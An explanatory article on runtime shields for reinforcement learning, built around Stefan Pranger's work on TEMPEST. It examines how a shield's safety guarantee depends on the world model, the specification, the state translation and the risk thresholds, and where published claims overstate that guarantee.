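# Stefan Pranger on what runtime shields can and cannot guarantee

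## What is a runtime shield, and what does its guarantee depend on?

A runtime shield is a software component that checks a learning agent's actions while the agent is operating, and blocks or replaces those that are too dangerous. Its designers compute it beforehand from a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings and a formal statement of what must never happen. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The idea of a shield predates its use in RL and comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. The first work on shielded RL appeared in 2018.

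Stefan Pranger is a doctoral researcher at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz). On his TU Graz page, *Stefan Pranger*, he describes himself as the main developer of TEMPEST, a tool that computes shields automatically. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the tool, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced TEMPESTPY, a library that makes it usable from Python, the language of most experimental work in reinforcement learning. He was also first author of *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, which TU Graz lists as a 2021 American Control Conference paper. His fullest account of what shields guarantee, and on which assumptions, is *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a *Communications of the ACM* article on which he is the last of five authors. *Explainably Safe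 Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2026) adds that trusting a shielded system requires understanding its behaviour as well as having a safety guarantee.

TU Graz also lists, by title only, talks on shielding that Pranger gave in July 2023, March 2025 and December 2025. He gave the March 2025 talk with Bettina Könighofer, an assistant professor in Graz and his regular co-author. No slides or recordings seem to be public, so his view has to be taken from the papers, nearly all of which are joint work.

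### The delivery drone

Könighofer and colleagues explain shields with the example of a drone that has to deliver a package in a city without hitting anything. They divide the city into a grid. Each cell is a state, and in each state the drone can fly north, east, south or west. A wind from the south-west makes the outcome uncertain. Cell 4A, for instance, has a building to the east (5A) and another to the north-east (5B). If the drone flies north from 4A, it reaches the free cell 4B with probability *p*, and the wind carries it into 5B with probability 1 − *p*. If it flies east, it hits a building whether or not the wind pushes it off course. A model made of states, actions and the probability of each next state after each action is a Markov decision process (MDP). The safety specification is a separate formal statement of what must never happen. In this example, the drone must never crash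 into a building, so the specification marks 5A and 5B as unsafe. It does not cover whether the package arrives, which is left to the agent.

Penalizing such a drone for crashing can help keep it off the walls, but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try an action to find out what it does, so the penalty arrives after the crash. Even after training, the agent picks whatever it estimates to be best on average, so it may accept a rare collision in exchange for a shortcut that saves time on every flight. In one of the article's experiments, the drone without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Pranger and Könighofer report something similar from a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield,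 it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Penalties do sometimes produce a safe agent. In another of the article's experiments, with a second drone in the same airspace, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them.

A shield works from the model instead of from experience. For each state *s* and action *a*, the software computes a risk:

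risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and P is the model's probability of landing in each. The horizon *h* is the number of steps considered, and *m* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining steps if the agent acts as safely as possible. Suppose the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time and only the next step counts. Flying north from 4A then has a risk of 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.05, and flying east has a risk of 1. A longer horizon would add the risk of reaching an unsafe state after 4B. The user sets a threshold δ, and the shield treats every action with a risk of at most δ as safe. At δ = 0.05, the drone may fly north from 4A but not east. The guarantee is absolute if the threshold is zero and the environment is treated as an opponent, and probabilistic if the threshold is higher.

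A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. This suits learning algorithms that accept such a list, including versions of several popular ones. If the list is empty, TEMPESTPY falls back on the least risky actions available. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if its risk is above δ, so it works with any learning algorithm. The user must supply the replacement rule. Pranger and Könighofer suggest the action with the lowest risk, the safe action that the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking. The guarantee holds only if the replacement is safe in the current state, which a fixed action may not be. For example, stopping in mid-air can be unsafe for a drone in a crosswind.

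This calculation does not use the agent's neural network, so it is the same however large, opaque or badly trained the network is. On TU Graz's *Bettina Könighofer* page, Könighofer presents this as the main advantage of shielding, saying that the output of a shielded system satisfies the specification "without ever analysing the software program" underneath.

### How a correctly computed shield can fail

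However, every step of the calculation uses the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Könighofer and colleagues, lists among its key insights that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that if the model misses something that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the harm. The first open problem listed at the end of the article is how to obtain a reliable world model. Könighofer says much the same in her own talks. At the end of her slides for a workshop in Paris, *Trusted Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, 2023), she praises formal methods for learned systems "if you have a nice model". In the abstract of a summer-school lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026), she calls an accurate world model the "central assumption" of the method.

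"Relative to the model" covers several problems, which need different remedies. Suppose the software has computed the drone's shield without error.

The model may still leave out a danger. Modellers omit some features on purpose, because a model of everything in the city would be far too large to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues give temperature and the delivery address as examples of what the drone's model can omit. But somebody has to decide what is irrelevant to safety, and temperature becomes relevant when a hard frost shortens the battery's life. The model can also be out of date. If it was built before a crane went up last week, the shield will permit a flight into the crane.

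A model can also include every possible outcome but assign the wrong probabilities. If the model assumes that the wind displaces the drone 5% of the time but the true figure is 20%, the one-step risk of flying north from 4A is 0.2, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 still allows it. One remedy, which the article recommends when data are too scarce to estimate probabilities, is to replace the wind with an opponent who always picks the worst outcome for the drone. This turns the MDP into a two-player game and protects against wrong probabilities, but not against missing outcomes. In the article's game, the opponent can only turn a flight north or east into a flight north-east, so the game doesn't cover a gust that carries the drone two cells at once.

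Even with a perfect model, a shield can permit harm if its specification is too narrow. The drone's specification concerns only buildings, so even if the model included a second drone and predicted its movements exactly, the shield would still permit a mid-air collision, because nobody had marked that state as unsafe. This failure is also the hardest to notice from the shield's own statistics, because they don't count harms outside the specification. By contrast, if the wind is stronger than the modellers assumed, the drone hits buildings more often than the model predicts, and an engineer can look for the reason.

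The guarantee also depends on matching the real world to the right state of the model. A finished shield is in effect a lookup table that maps each model state to a list of safe actions or a replacement action. The drone's sensors deliver coordinates, distances or images, which have to be turned into a model state such as "cell 4A". In TEMPESTPY, users write a translation function in Python, τ, to do this. It takes an observation and returns a value for every variable of the model, and the shield then looks up the resulting state. In the easy case, τ just copies the agent's coordinates. With a coarser model, it has to round continuous measurements to the nearest modelled value, which can go wrong at the edge of a cell. If τ puts the drone in 3A when it is really in 4A, the shield will allow it to fly east, because both possible next cells from 3A are free and the one-step risk is zero, but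 the drone will hit a wall.

A τ that only copies coordinates is a few lines long and easy to check. But if the observation is a camera image, τ has to contain an image classifier, which nowadays means a neural network, so the user must again trust the kind of component that the shield was meant to save them from trusting. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that while a shield ensures the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Their basic account assumes that the shield knows the precise state, which they concede may be unrealistic. For agents that observe only part of the state, researchers can sometimes compute more cautious shields, which permit an action only where it is safe despite the missing information. These shields also need a model of the sensor and its errors, so they depend even more on modelling.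 TEMPEST could not compute them in 2021 because it supported only games with perfect information, and Pranger and colleagues left the rest to future work.

### "Correctness of the entire system"

This is in tension with a sentence on Pranger's TU Graz staff page, which says that TEMPEST constructs shields that provably "guarantee correctness of the entire system". The 2021 tool paper makes the milder claim that shields "guarantee the correctness of running systems". Neither phrase mentions a model. We should not give a staff page too much weight, but we can still ask what would have to hold for the sentence to be true.

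Some of the gap is a matter of vocabulary. In formal methods a system is "correct" if it satisfies its specification, whatever that specification happens to contain, and "the entire system" most naturally means the agent and the shield together, in contrast to a proof about one component. Even on that reading the sentence needs conditions. For a shield that tolerates no risk they come to this:

- Whatever happens in reality after a permitted action, τ must translate the new situation into one of the next states that the model provides for that action.
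- Every situation that people would count as harmful must translate into a state marked unsafe.
- The agent must start in the winning region, the set of states in which it has at least one safe action.

Given these, the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The shield permits only actions whose modelled outcomes all lie in the winning region, which contains no unsafe states. The real outcome is always one of the modelled ones, so the agent never leaves the region. If the shield's threshold is above zero, the model's probabilities must also be right, or at least overstate the danger.

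For outcomes, the guarantee requires only that the model include all behaviour that can occur in reality. If the model also includes behaviour that never occurs, the guarantee still holds, but the shield may be more cautious than necessary.

To justify the word "provably", the software must also calculate soundly, and Pranger's later work corrects the earlier work on this point. Pranger and Könighofer write that before the 2026 version, TEMPEST lacked sound algorithms for stochastic games, the models that combine chance with an opponent. The 2021 tool solved its games by value iteration, which improves an estimate round by round. For a horizon of 14 steps, as in the 2021 examples, 14 rounds give the exact value. For an unlimited horizon there is no last round, and small changes between rounds do not show how far the estimate still is from the true value. Using "provably" for games with an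 unlimited horizon was therefore premature until 2026.

The sentence on the page is defensible with those conditions added, but it is far too strong if the entire system includes the camera, the weather and pedestrians. The 2025 article, which also lists Pranger as an author, explains much better what a shield proves.

### Generating the world and the model together

Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a "formidable challenge", but their library MiniGridSafe avoids this for small grid worlds. It extends MiniGrid, a popular library of such worlds for RL experiments, with features that matter for safety: slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat themselves, and other actors that patrol, wander or give chase. From the definition of a grid world, it also generates the matching model in PRISM, the modelling language that TEMPEST reads. The user makes one function call and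 need not look at the resulting model. Pranger and Könighofer describe the environment and model as "aligned by construction", so the translation function is no longer needed.

How well the model matches the grid depends on the translator. TU Graz's exercise sheet *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) uses a separate program, Minigrid2PRISM, as the translator and tells students they may assume that most parts of the framework work as intended. A bug in the translator would bring the mismatch back. Minigrid2PRISM reduces this risk by generating readable models, with named formulas for walls, regions and movement rules that a user can compare with the grid.

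The model is also not always an exact copy of the environment. In one of the paper's two test worlds, a blue adversary walks a fixed patrol route. The generated model leaves out the route and allows the adversary any available move. This kind of inaccuracy is harmless because the real patrol is one of the behaviours the model covers. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary, while the unshielded agent was still running into it at the end of training. In the lava world, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents fell into the lava a few times, which a threshold above zero permits.

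These runs are good evidence that the software computes and applies shields properly, but they don't show what happens when the model is wrong, because the library derived each model from the same grid the agent trained on. The model matches the simulator because a definition file sets how the simulator behaves, and the translator can read that file. If the file gives a tile a slip probability of 0.1, the model can use the same number, whereas no such file exists for a city. Even in the simulator, the user decides what counts as harm by asking for a shield against lava rather than something else.

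Pranger and Könighofer plan automatic translations for more libraries, including the robotics library Isaac Lab. Such a translation would align a shield with the simulated robot. Someone would still have to show that the physical robot slips, stalls and overshoots only in ways that the simulated robot can.

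## When is the guarantee absolute, and when is it only probabilistic?

The guarantee is absolute in the two-player version of the model, where an opponent picks each action's outcome from those the model lists. The drone loses this safety game if it ever enters an unsafe state.

### Working backwards from the crash

Könighofer and colleagues solve this game backwards. Their algorithm keeps a list of dangerous states, starting with the unsafe ones. Each round adds every state where the opponent can answer any move by the agent with one that leads to a state already on the list. For example, in a version of the game where the drone flies only north or east, the opponent can answer either move from cell 4A by pushing the drone into the building at 5B, so the first round adds 4A. If 4B is added too, the next round adds 3A, because the opponent can send the drone from 3A to 4B after either move.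 The algorithm stops at a fixpoint, when a round adds nothing new. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

The states that are never added to the list form the winning region. Each has at least one action that keeps the drone off the list however the opponent replies, since otherwise a further round would have added that state. The shield allows exactly these actions, so a drone that starts in the winning region never leaves it. The shield also blocks only what it must, because after any blocked action the opponent can force a crash. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates both properties as a theorem for a threshold of zero, where one shield can make every agent safe and never interfere with an agent that was already safe.

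An absolute guarantee must cover a one-in-a-million gust just as it covers a daily one. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this can be overly conservative, and give the example of sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. It is too optimistic to assume that they never fail, but a game in which the opponent can make them fail at every step is too pessimistic to be useful. Sometimes an absolute guarantee is impossible, for instance if other aircraft may behave so erratically that no action rules out a collision. The practical answer is then to lower the requirement. Even where an absolute shield exists, it may leave the agent very little freedom. In a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that such a shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that cared only about reward.

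### Risk, threshold and horizon

A probabilistic shield keeps the model's probabilities. Its risk formula uses *m*, the lowest achievable probability of disaster, which the software computes recursively:

*m*(*s*, *h*) = min over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum on the right is the risk of action *a*, so *m* is the risk of the best action available. Unsafe states have *m* = 1 at every horizon, and all other states have *m* = 0 when no steps remain. The software starts from these values and computes *m* for longer horizons, one step at a time. If the model contains an opponent, the formula takes the maximum instead of the minimum wherever the opponent moves. The winning region now consists of the states with at least one action whose risk is at most δ.

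Könighofer and colleagues often use a finite horizon, because anything that has a small probability at every step will happen eventually. If every action carries a 0.001 chance of a crash, the drone has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 steps. Over an unbounded horizon it is certain to crash, so every action has a risk of 1 and any threshold below 1 blocks them all. The shield becomes "(almost) as conservative" as an absolute one. The "almost" covers environments where the agent can reach lasting safety. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava world, the shields used an unbounded horizon and still left the agent room to learn, because it could get off the slippery tiles for good. Where a finite horizon is needed, the 2025 article suggests setting it to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

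Even a threshold of zero may not guarantee safety if the horizon is finite. Suppose the horizon is four steps and the drone is about to enter a one-way alley that ends in a wall six steps ahead. The risk of a crash within four steps is zero, so the shield allows the drone to enter. Once the wall is within four steps, every action has a risk of 1.

With δ = 0 and an unbounded horizon, this cannot happen. If an action has zero risk, every possible next state has *m* = 0, because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if each term is. Each of those states also has an action with zero risk, so the guarantee holds at every step. The allowed actions are the same as in the safety game, where the opponent can pick any outcome that has a nonzero probability.

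### Four steps with a limit of 0.1

A positive threshold does not carry over in this way. Könighofer and colleagues show why with a thought experiment. An agent passes through four states. In each it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The specification requires the probability of disaster within the four steps to be at most 0.1. Any agent that takes B at most once satisfies it.

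A shield with δ = 0.1 allows B in all four states. In the first state, the risk of B is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1. The second term is zero because the calculation assumes that the agent will take A from then on. If the agent survives and chooses B again, the shield makes the same assumption and again calculates a risk of 0.1. An agent that always takes B therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit, even though no single decision exceeded it.

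The article considers three rules that a shield could follow here:

| Rule | When the agent may take B | Probability of disaster if it takes B whenever it may |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each decision separately | Always | 0.34 |
| Keep a risk budget for the run | Once | 0.10 |
| Ban B | Never | 0 |

The authors choose to judge each decision separately. This matches the principle of the absolute shield, which allows any action after which safe behaviour is still possible. The ban works in this example, but they reject it because in general it leads to states where every action is forbidden even though safe policies exist.

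Könighofer and colleagues associate the risk budget with permissive policies. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) defines these policies more strictly, requiring every strategy that keeps to the allowed actions to satisfy the specification. Könighofer and colleagues object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they forbid actions because of risks the agent has already survived.

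Whether survived risks should count depends on what the limit is for. For a single drone that has come through the first B, that danger is past. But an operator who sends out 1,000 drones and accepts 100 crashes has to count both risks, because the first B destroys 100 drones on average and the second destroys 90 of the remaining 900. A limit on the probability of disaster within four steps also counts both, so judging each decision separately does not enforce it. The authors call this the "clear downside" of their choice.

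Pranger and Könighofer are less careful in 2026, when they write that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" whatever the environment does. In the four-step example, this is true if the threshold limits the risk of each decision, but not if it limits the risk of the whole run. Their definition of δ supports the per-decision reading, but their sample code sets a threshold of 0.05 for a property over 15 steps, and a user could easily take this to mean that at most one run in twenty will fail. The claim holds on both readings in their experiment with an adversary, because the threshold was zero and the horizon unbounded.

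A positive threshold still gives a weaker bound for the whole run. If the horizon is unbounded and the fallback is the least risky action, each decision adds at most δ to the lowest achievable probability of disaster. A run of *n* decisions from state *s*₀ therefore fails with probability at most *m*(*s*₀) + *n* · δ. For the four-step example, this gives 0.4. To lower the bound to 0.1, the user would have to set δ = 0.025, which blocks B in every state and so has the same effect as the ban.

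### Limiting the risk of a whole run

Heck and colleagues, who include Sebastian Junges, a co-author of the 2025 article, prove that no shield that only watches the agent can both always keep risk within a set limit and never block an agent that was already within it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a deadly one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. An agent that would take the deadly action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. The shield sees only the room the agent enters. Blocking the deadly action there may interfere with an agent that was within the limit, but allowing it in both rooms lets the other agent die. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

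Designers therefore have to give something up. Heck and colleagues' "optimistic" shield keeps a running total of the extra risk, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it. In the four-step example, the first B uses up the whole 0.1, so the shield blocks the second. In the two-room example, it allows the deadly action in either room because it calculates risk using the best case for the room the agent did not enter. Their "pessimistic" shield uses the worst case and blocks both deadly actions. Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of past behaviour, adding one permission at a time and checking that the shield as a whole remains safe.

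In their experiments, one power-management task limited the probability of failure to 0.05. A shield that judged each action separately, by the risk it added, allowed every action, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. A shield built from logs kept the probability to 0.050 and still allowed 85% of the agent's choices.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by requiring more information from the agent. They attach a remaining risk budget to every state. With each action, the agent must also assign a budget to each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed its current one. In the four-step example, B uses up the budget of 0.1 and leaves zero for later. Before the coin toss, the agent would have to assign, say, 1 to the left room and 0 to the right,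 which gives the shield information about the agent's plan that it would otherwise lack. They prove that any agent restricted in this way keeps the risk over the whole run within the limit, and that the best such agent earns close to the highest reward that any safe agent could.

This weakens the objection that risk budgets are hard to compute. The method needs a tight upper bound on the minimum risk of each state, and TEMPEST already computes minimum risks. Most of the extra work is left to the agent, which must learn to allocate a budget as well as to act.

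### When no action is safe enough

A positive threshold can also let the agent into states where no action is within the threshold. Risk is an average, so an action with a 5% chance of leading to a state where a safety violation is certain and a 95% chance of leading to a perfectly safe one has a risk of 0.05. A shield with δ = 0.05 allows it. If the agent ends up in the unsafe state, every action exceeds the threshold and the shield needs a fallback.

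If the fallback is to allow the least risky action, and the two remaining actions have risks of 0.3 and 0.6, the shield allows the first, even though its risk is six times the threshold. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a looser version in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which allows every action within a set margin of the safest. They acknowledge that their shield ignores accumulated risk and that the agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds. With δ = 0 and an unbounded horizon, an agent that starts in the winning region never needs a fallback.

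A relative threshold compares each action with the safest one available, so at least one action is always allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced it because in some states every action is risky and an absolute limit would block them all. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allowed an action if its probability of staying safe over two steps was at least 0.95 times that of the safest action. If the safest action has a 0.5 probability of staying safe, this rule also allows one with a probability of 0.475, which is more likely to be unsafe than safe. The threshold limits how much safety the agent gives up in one decision, but not how much danger it is in. The losses can also compound over many decisions, and giving up 5% at each of 14 decisions cuts the chance of staying safe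 to less than half of what it would otherwise be.

Tappler and colleagues credit their construction to Jansen and colleagues, but Jansen's 2018 rule compares actions by their probability of disaster, while Tappler's 2022 rule compares them by their probability of staying safe. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001 and the ratio is 0.95, the 2018 rule allows risks up to about 0.00105, and the 2022 rule allows risks up to about 0.051, nearly fifty times as much. If a risk-free action exists, the 2018 rule blocks every risky one.

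### Sound computation for games

Over an unbounded horizon, whether "provably" is justified also depends on when value iteration stops. Its estimates start at zero for every state that is not unsafe and only rise, so they never exceed the true values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that safety needs an upper bound, since a shield based on underestimated risks can allow actions it should block. Suppose every action available to a drone in a closed courtyard carries a 0.0009 chance of a crash, and the software stops once a round changes the estimate by less than 0.001. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0009, so the software stops, although the true risk of an eventual crash is 1. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, write that for lack of practical error bounds "even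 the most used model checkers could return arbitrarily wrong results".

A sound method adds a second estimate that starts at 1 and comes down. It stops when the two estimates are close enough, so the user knows the maximum error. Loops make this difficult. If the opponent can move back and forth between two states, each state can hold the other's upper estimate at 1 forever. In an MDP, the software can merge such a loop into one state. In a stochastic game, the states in the loop may belong to different players and have different true risks, so merging them can give a wrong answer. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) gave the first stopping rule for these games, which analyses the loops and corrects the upper estimate. Pranger and Könighofer built a later version of this method into TEMPEST in 2026.

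Risk can build up over a run even when the risk values are sound. In the four-step example, the risk of 0.1 at each step was exact, and the agent still failed with probability 0.34.

### Avoiding a crash and arriving

Shields enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation of a safety property can be proved from a finite record of the system's behaviour. "The drone never collides" is a safety property, and so is "the drone arrives within 30 minutes", because anyone can check after 30 minutes whether it has arrived. "The drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property. No finite record can prove that it was violated, because a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive.

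A shield blocks actions that would make a violation possible or too likely. With a liveness property, there may be no such action. If a drone keeps circling instead of flying to its destination, each extra circle is harmless by itself because the drone could still arrive afterwards, so the shield never blocks one. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can at least keep the agent out of states from which it can't arrive, for example by preventing it from draining the battery on the way. To show that the agent will arrive, they need an assumption about its behavior, such as that it keeps trying random actions with some fixed probability. That may hold during training, but operators often switch random exploration off afterwards, as Tappler and colleagues did when they ran their trained agents.

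Setting a deadline turns arrival into a safety property, but the shield must then take over part of the agent's task. Its model must include the destination and a clock, and as the deadline approaches, the shield will block every action except flying towards the goal. If the opponent in a safety game can keep blowing the drone back, no shield can guarantee arrival by any deadline.

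## Can a shield keep its guarantee when the environment is unknown or changes?

Wrong probabilities in the model can invalidate the guarantee of a shield with a positive threshold, but not that of a shield with a threshold of zero and an unbounded horizon. An outcome missing from the model can invalidate either guarantee. In 2020, Pranger and his co-authors assumed that the possible outcomes were known and estimated their probabilities at runtime. In 2022, they tried to learn the outcomes as well.

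### Estimating the probabilities at runtime

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), Pranger, Bloem and colleagues explain their method with traffic lights. A controller at a crossing decides whether the north-south or the east-west road gets the next green light. The shield receives this command and either passes it on or switches it to the other road. A state of the model consists of the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads and the controller's current command. The modellers know which states can follow which, since only a few cars can arrive or leave in one step, but they don't know how likely each transition is.

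For every state and shield action, the software keeps a number for each possible next state, which is roughly a count of how often that state has followed. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the sum of the counts. (In statistical terms, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1.) Ordinary counting would add 1 for each new observation and leave the rest alone. Because traffic changes, Pranger and colleagues first multiply all the old counts by a discount factor λ below 1:

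α_j ← λ · α_j + 1 for the next state that occurred, and α_j ← λ · α_j for all others

In the paper's worked example, each of the four queues can grow by one car, shrink by one or stay the same, and the controller can issue one of two commands. This gives 3⁴ · 2 = 162 possible next states. Each starts with a count of 1, so its estimated probability is 1/162 ≈ 0.006. With λ = 0.9, one observation raises the count of the observed state to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and lowers the other 161 counts to 0.9. The counts now add up to 161 · 0.9 + 1.9 = 146.8, so the estimate for the observed state is 1.9/146.8 ≈ 0.013, about twice what it was before the observation.

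The starting counts soon lose their influence. Each update multiplies the total count by λ and adds 1, so the total settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. In the single-crossing experiment, Pranger and colleagues used λ = 0.3, which gives a total of about 1.4. The latest observation contributes 1 to that total, so it has 70% of the weight in the estimate. The one before it has 21%, and all earlier ones together have 9%.

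This would be dangerous in a shield meant to limit the risk of a crash. Suppose the drone's software used this method to estimate the chance of a gust at cell 4A from regular wind readings, and 20% of the readings were gusts. After any three calm readings in a row, the estimate would be below 0.03, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would let the drone fly north. The last three readings would all be calm about half the time. A λ closer to 1 gives steadier estimates but reacts more slowly to real changes. In the traffic simulations, other values of λ changed the waiting times only slightly.

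### The traffic experiments

In principle a queue can have any length, so the full model is infinite. The software computes the shield from a finite abstraction, which treats any queue longer than a cut-off as if it were exactly that long. With a cut-off of 3, a queue of three cars and a queue of eleven are the same state. At fixed intervals, the software checks whether any queue has exceeded its cut-off and, if so, raises the cut-off to the longest queue observed. It then builds a new abstraction from the current estimates and computes a new shield to replace the old one.

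Pranger and colleagues tested this in SUMO, a traffic simulator. In the first scenario, a controller at a single crossing gave each direction a green light for 20 seconds at a time. After 500 seconds, the east-west road began to receive 65% of arriving cars, and waiting times climbed without a shield. The adaptive shields reduced them "by orders of magnitude". The software first replaced the shield at 1,000 seconds and every 500 seconds after that, so the shield still used a model of the old traffic for the first 500 seconds after the change.

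The abstraction also took time to adapt. Pranger and colleagues gave the shield a fixed penalty of 5, 7 or 9 for changing a command, and the shields with higher penalties began to intervene later. With all cut-offs at 3, the largest imbalance the model can represent is three cars, so intervening rarely appears worth a high penalty. By 6,000 seconds, the cut-off for one road had risen to between 11 and 13, and all three shields performed equally well.

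The second scenario used part of the Helsinki road network, with a controller optimized for normal traffic. Pranger and colleagues blocked a section of highway from step 1,000 to step 6,000, which sent the cars onto smaller roads. They placed a separate shield at each of six junctions, two on the highway and four on side roads. Waiting times were again orders of magnitude shorter than with the unshielded controller.

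These are good results for traffic control, but they don't show that an adaptive shield can guarantee safety, because nothing in the model was marked as unsafe. Each shield minimized the long-run average of this cost per step:

½ · |max(*n*, *s*) − max(*e*, *w*)| + ½ · (cost of changing the command, if the shield changed it)

The first term is the difference between the longest north-south queue and the longest east-west queue. Its long-run average can be low even if disasters happen, as long as they are rare enough. In a third scenario, Pranger and colleagues applied the same method to bus waiting times, and the shield shortened them but made things worse for other traffic. This is useful, but it is optimization rather than enforcement of a safety specification.

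The abstract states the aim of ensuring that an agent under uncertainty "will at runtime strictly adhere" to safety and performance requirements, but the paper later describes the shields more accurately as "optimal w.r.t. our knowledge of the environment". That knowledge consists of single estimates, with no bound on how wrong they may be. The software would still run if the queue costs were replaced with the drone's crash specification, but the computed risk could be far too low until the estimates had adjusted and a new shield was in place. At a crossing, such a delay means some extra waiting, but a drone may crash into a crane that went up since the last update.

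The method also makes the shield less independent of the agent. Its model includes the controller, whose next command is part of the state, and the software estimates the controller's behavior together with the traffic. The shield works with any controller, and the abstract calls it independent of the controller. But if an operator retrains the controller and its behavior changes, the model is out of date even though the traffic is the same. An ordinary shield doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on assumptions about which action the agent will choose.

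### Learning which outcomes are possible

Tappler and colleagues did not assume a known structure. Their agents crossed slippery grid worlds with pits, and the first shield allowed every action because there was no model yet. After each round of 1,000 training episodes, a program learned a new model from all episodes recorded so far, and TEMPEST computed the next shield from it. The program first arranged the episodes in a tree, where they shared a branch until they diverged. It then merged points in the tree whose continuations did not differ significantly, and turned the recorded frequencies into probabilities.

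The approach still needs some prior knowledge, because the user has to supply a function that reduces each position to the features relevant to safety. Here these were the terrain type and the directions in which a neighbouring tile held a pit. If the user leaves out a relevant feature, the model will lack it however much data is collected.

A learned model also has gaps, because in many states the agent has never tried some of the actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues optimistically assume that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, so the shield tends to allow it and the agent can find out what it does. For the final shield, they propose assuming that an untried action leads straight to a violation, which would have blocked exploration if used from the start. This pessimistic assumption protects only against actions that are missing from the data altogether. If the agent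 tried an action once and happened not to slip, the model may give the harmless outcome a probability of 1.

They tested three layouts in eight sizes, 24 worlds in all, and repeated each experiment 30 times with 30 rounds of training. In the zigzag worlds, the direct route crosses slippery tiles beside pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest. In the fourth smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The results were similar in the worlds with walls. In the largest of those, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still didn't by the end of training. In the slippery-shortcut worlds, the shield had hardly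 any effect at any size, perhaps because the pits were farther from the best routes.

Learned shields can therefore speed up training and prevent many falls, but they don't protect the agent early in training, when it knows least. In the zigzag worlds, agents with and without a shield kept falling into pits during this phase. In the largest of these worlds, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training, and the authors suspect that some learned models had missed safety-relevant information. They concede that they "cannot enforce absolute safety", because the agent has to experience some violations before the model can contain them. A better learning algorithm could reduce the number of violations, but without prior knowledge it could not eliminate them.

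### Putting a bound on the error

A single estimate doesn't show whether it rests on too little data. Brorholt and colleagues return to the 2020 setting, where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, but they enforce a safety specification and replace each estimate with an interval. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A "robust" shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

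They compare three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one guarantees, for a finite amount of data, that all its intervals contain the true values with a chosen probability. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, and it needs a lot of data. At 95% confidence, 1,000 trials of an action estimate the probability of one outcome only to within about 0.04 either way, which is almost as large as the threshold of 0.05 that Brorholt and colleagues used. The default method produces useful intervals sooner but lacks the guarantee.

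With the default method, the shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy from 40.1% to zero in a task with a safe road and a risky one, and from 99.2% to 3.9% in a task near a gravity well. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe. The other plane moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn. The shield mostly had to use its fallback because no action met the threshold. During training, the agent also took a random action 5% of the time without consulting the shield, to collect data on actions the shield would have blocked. Even with perfect intervals, the threshold would limit only the risk of each decision, not of the whole run.

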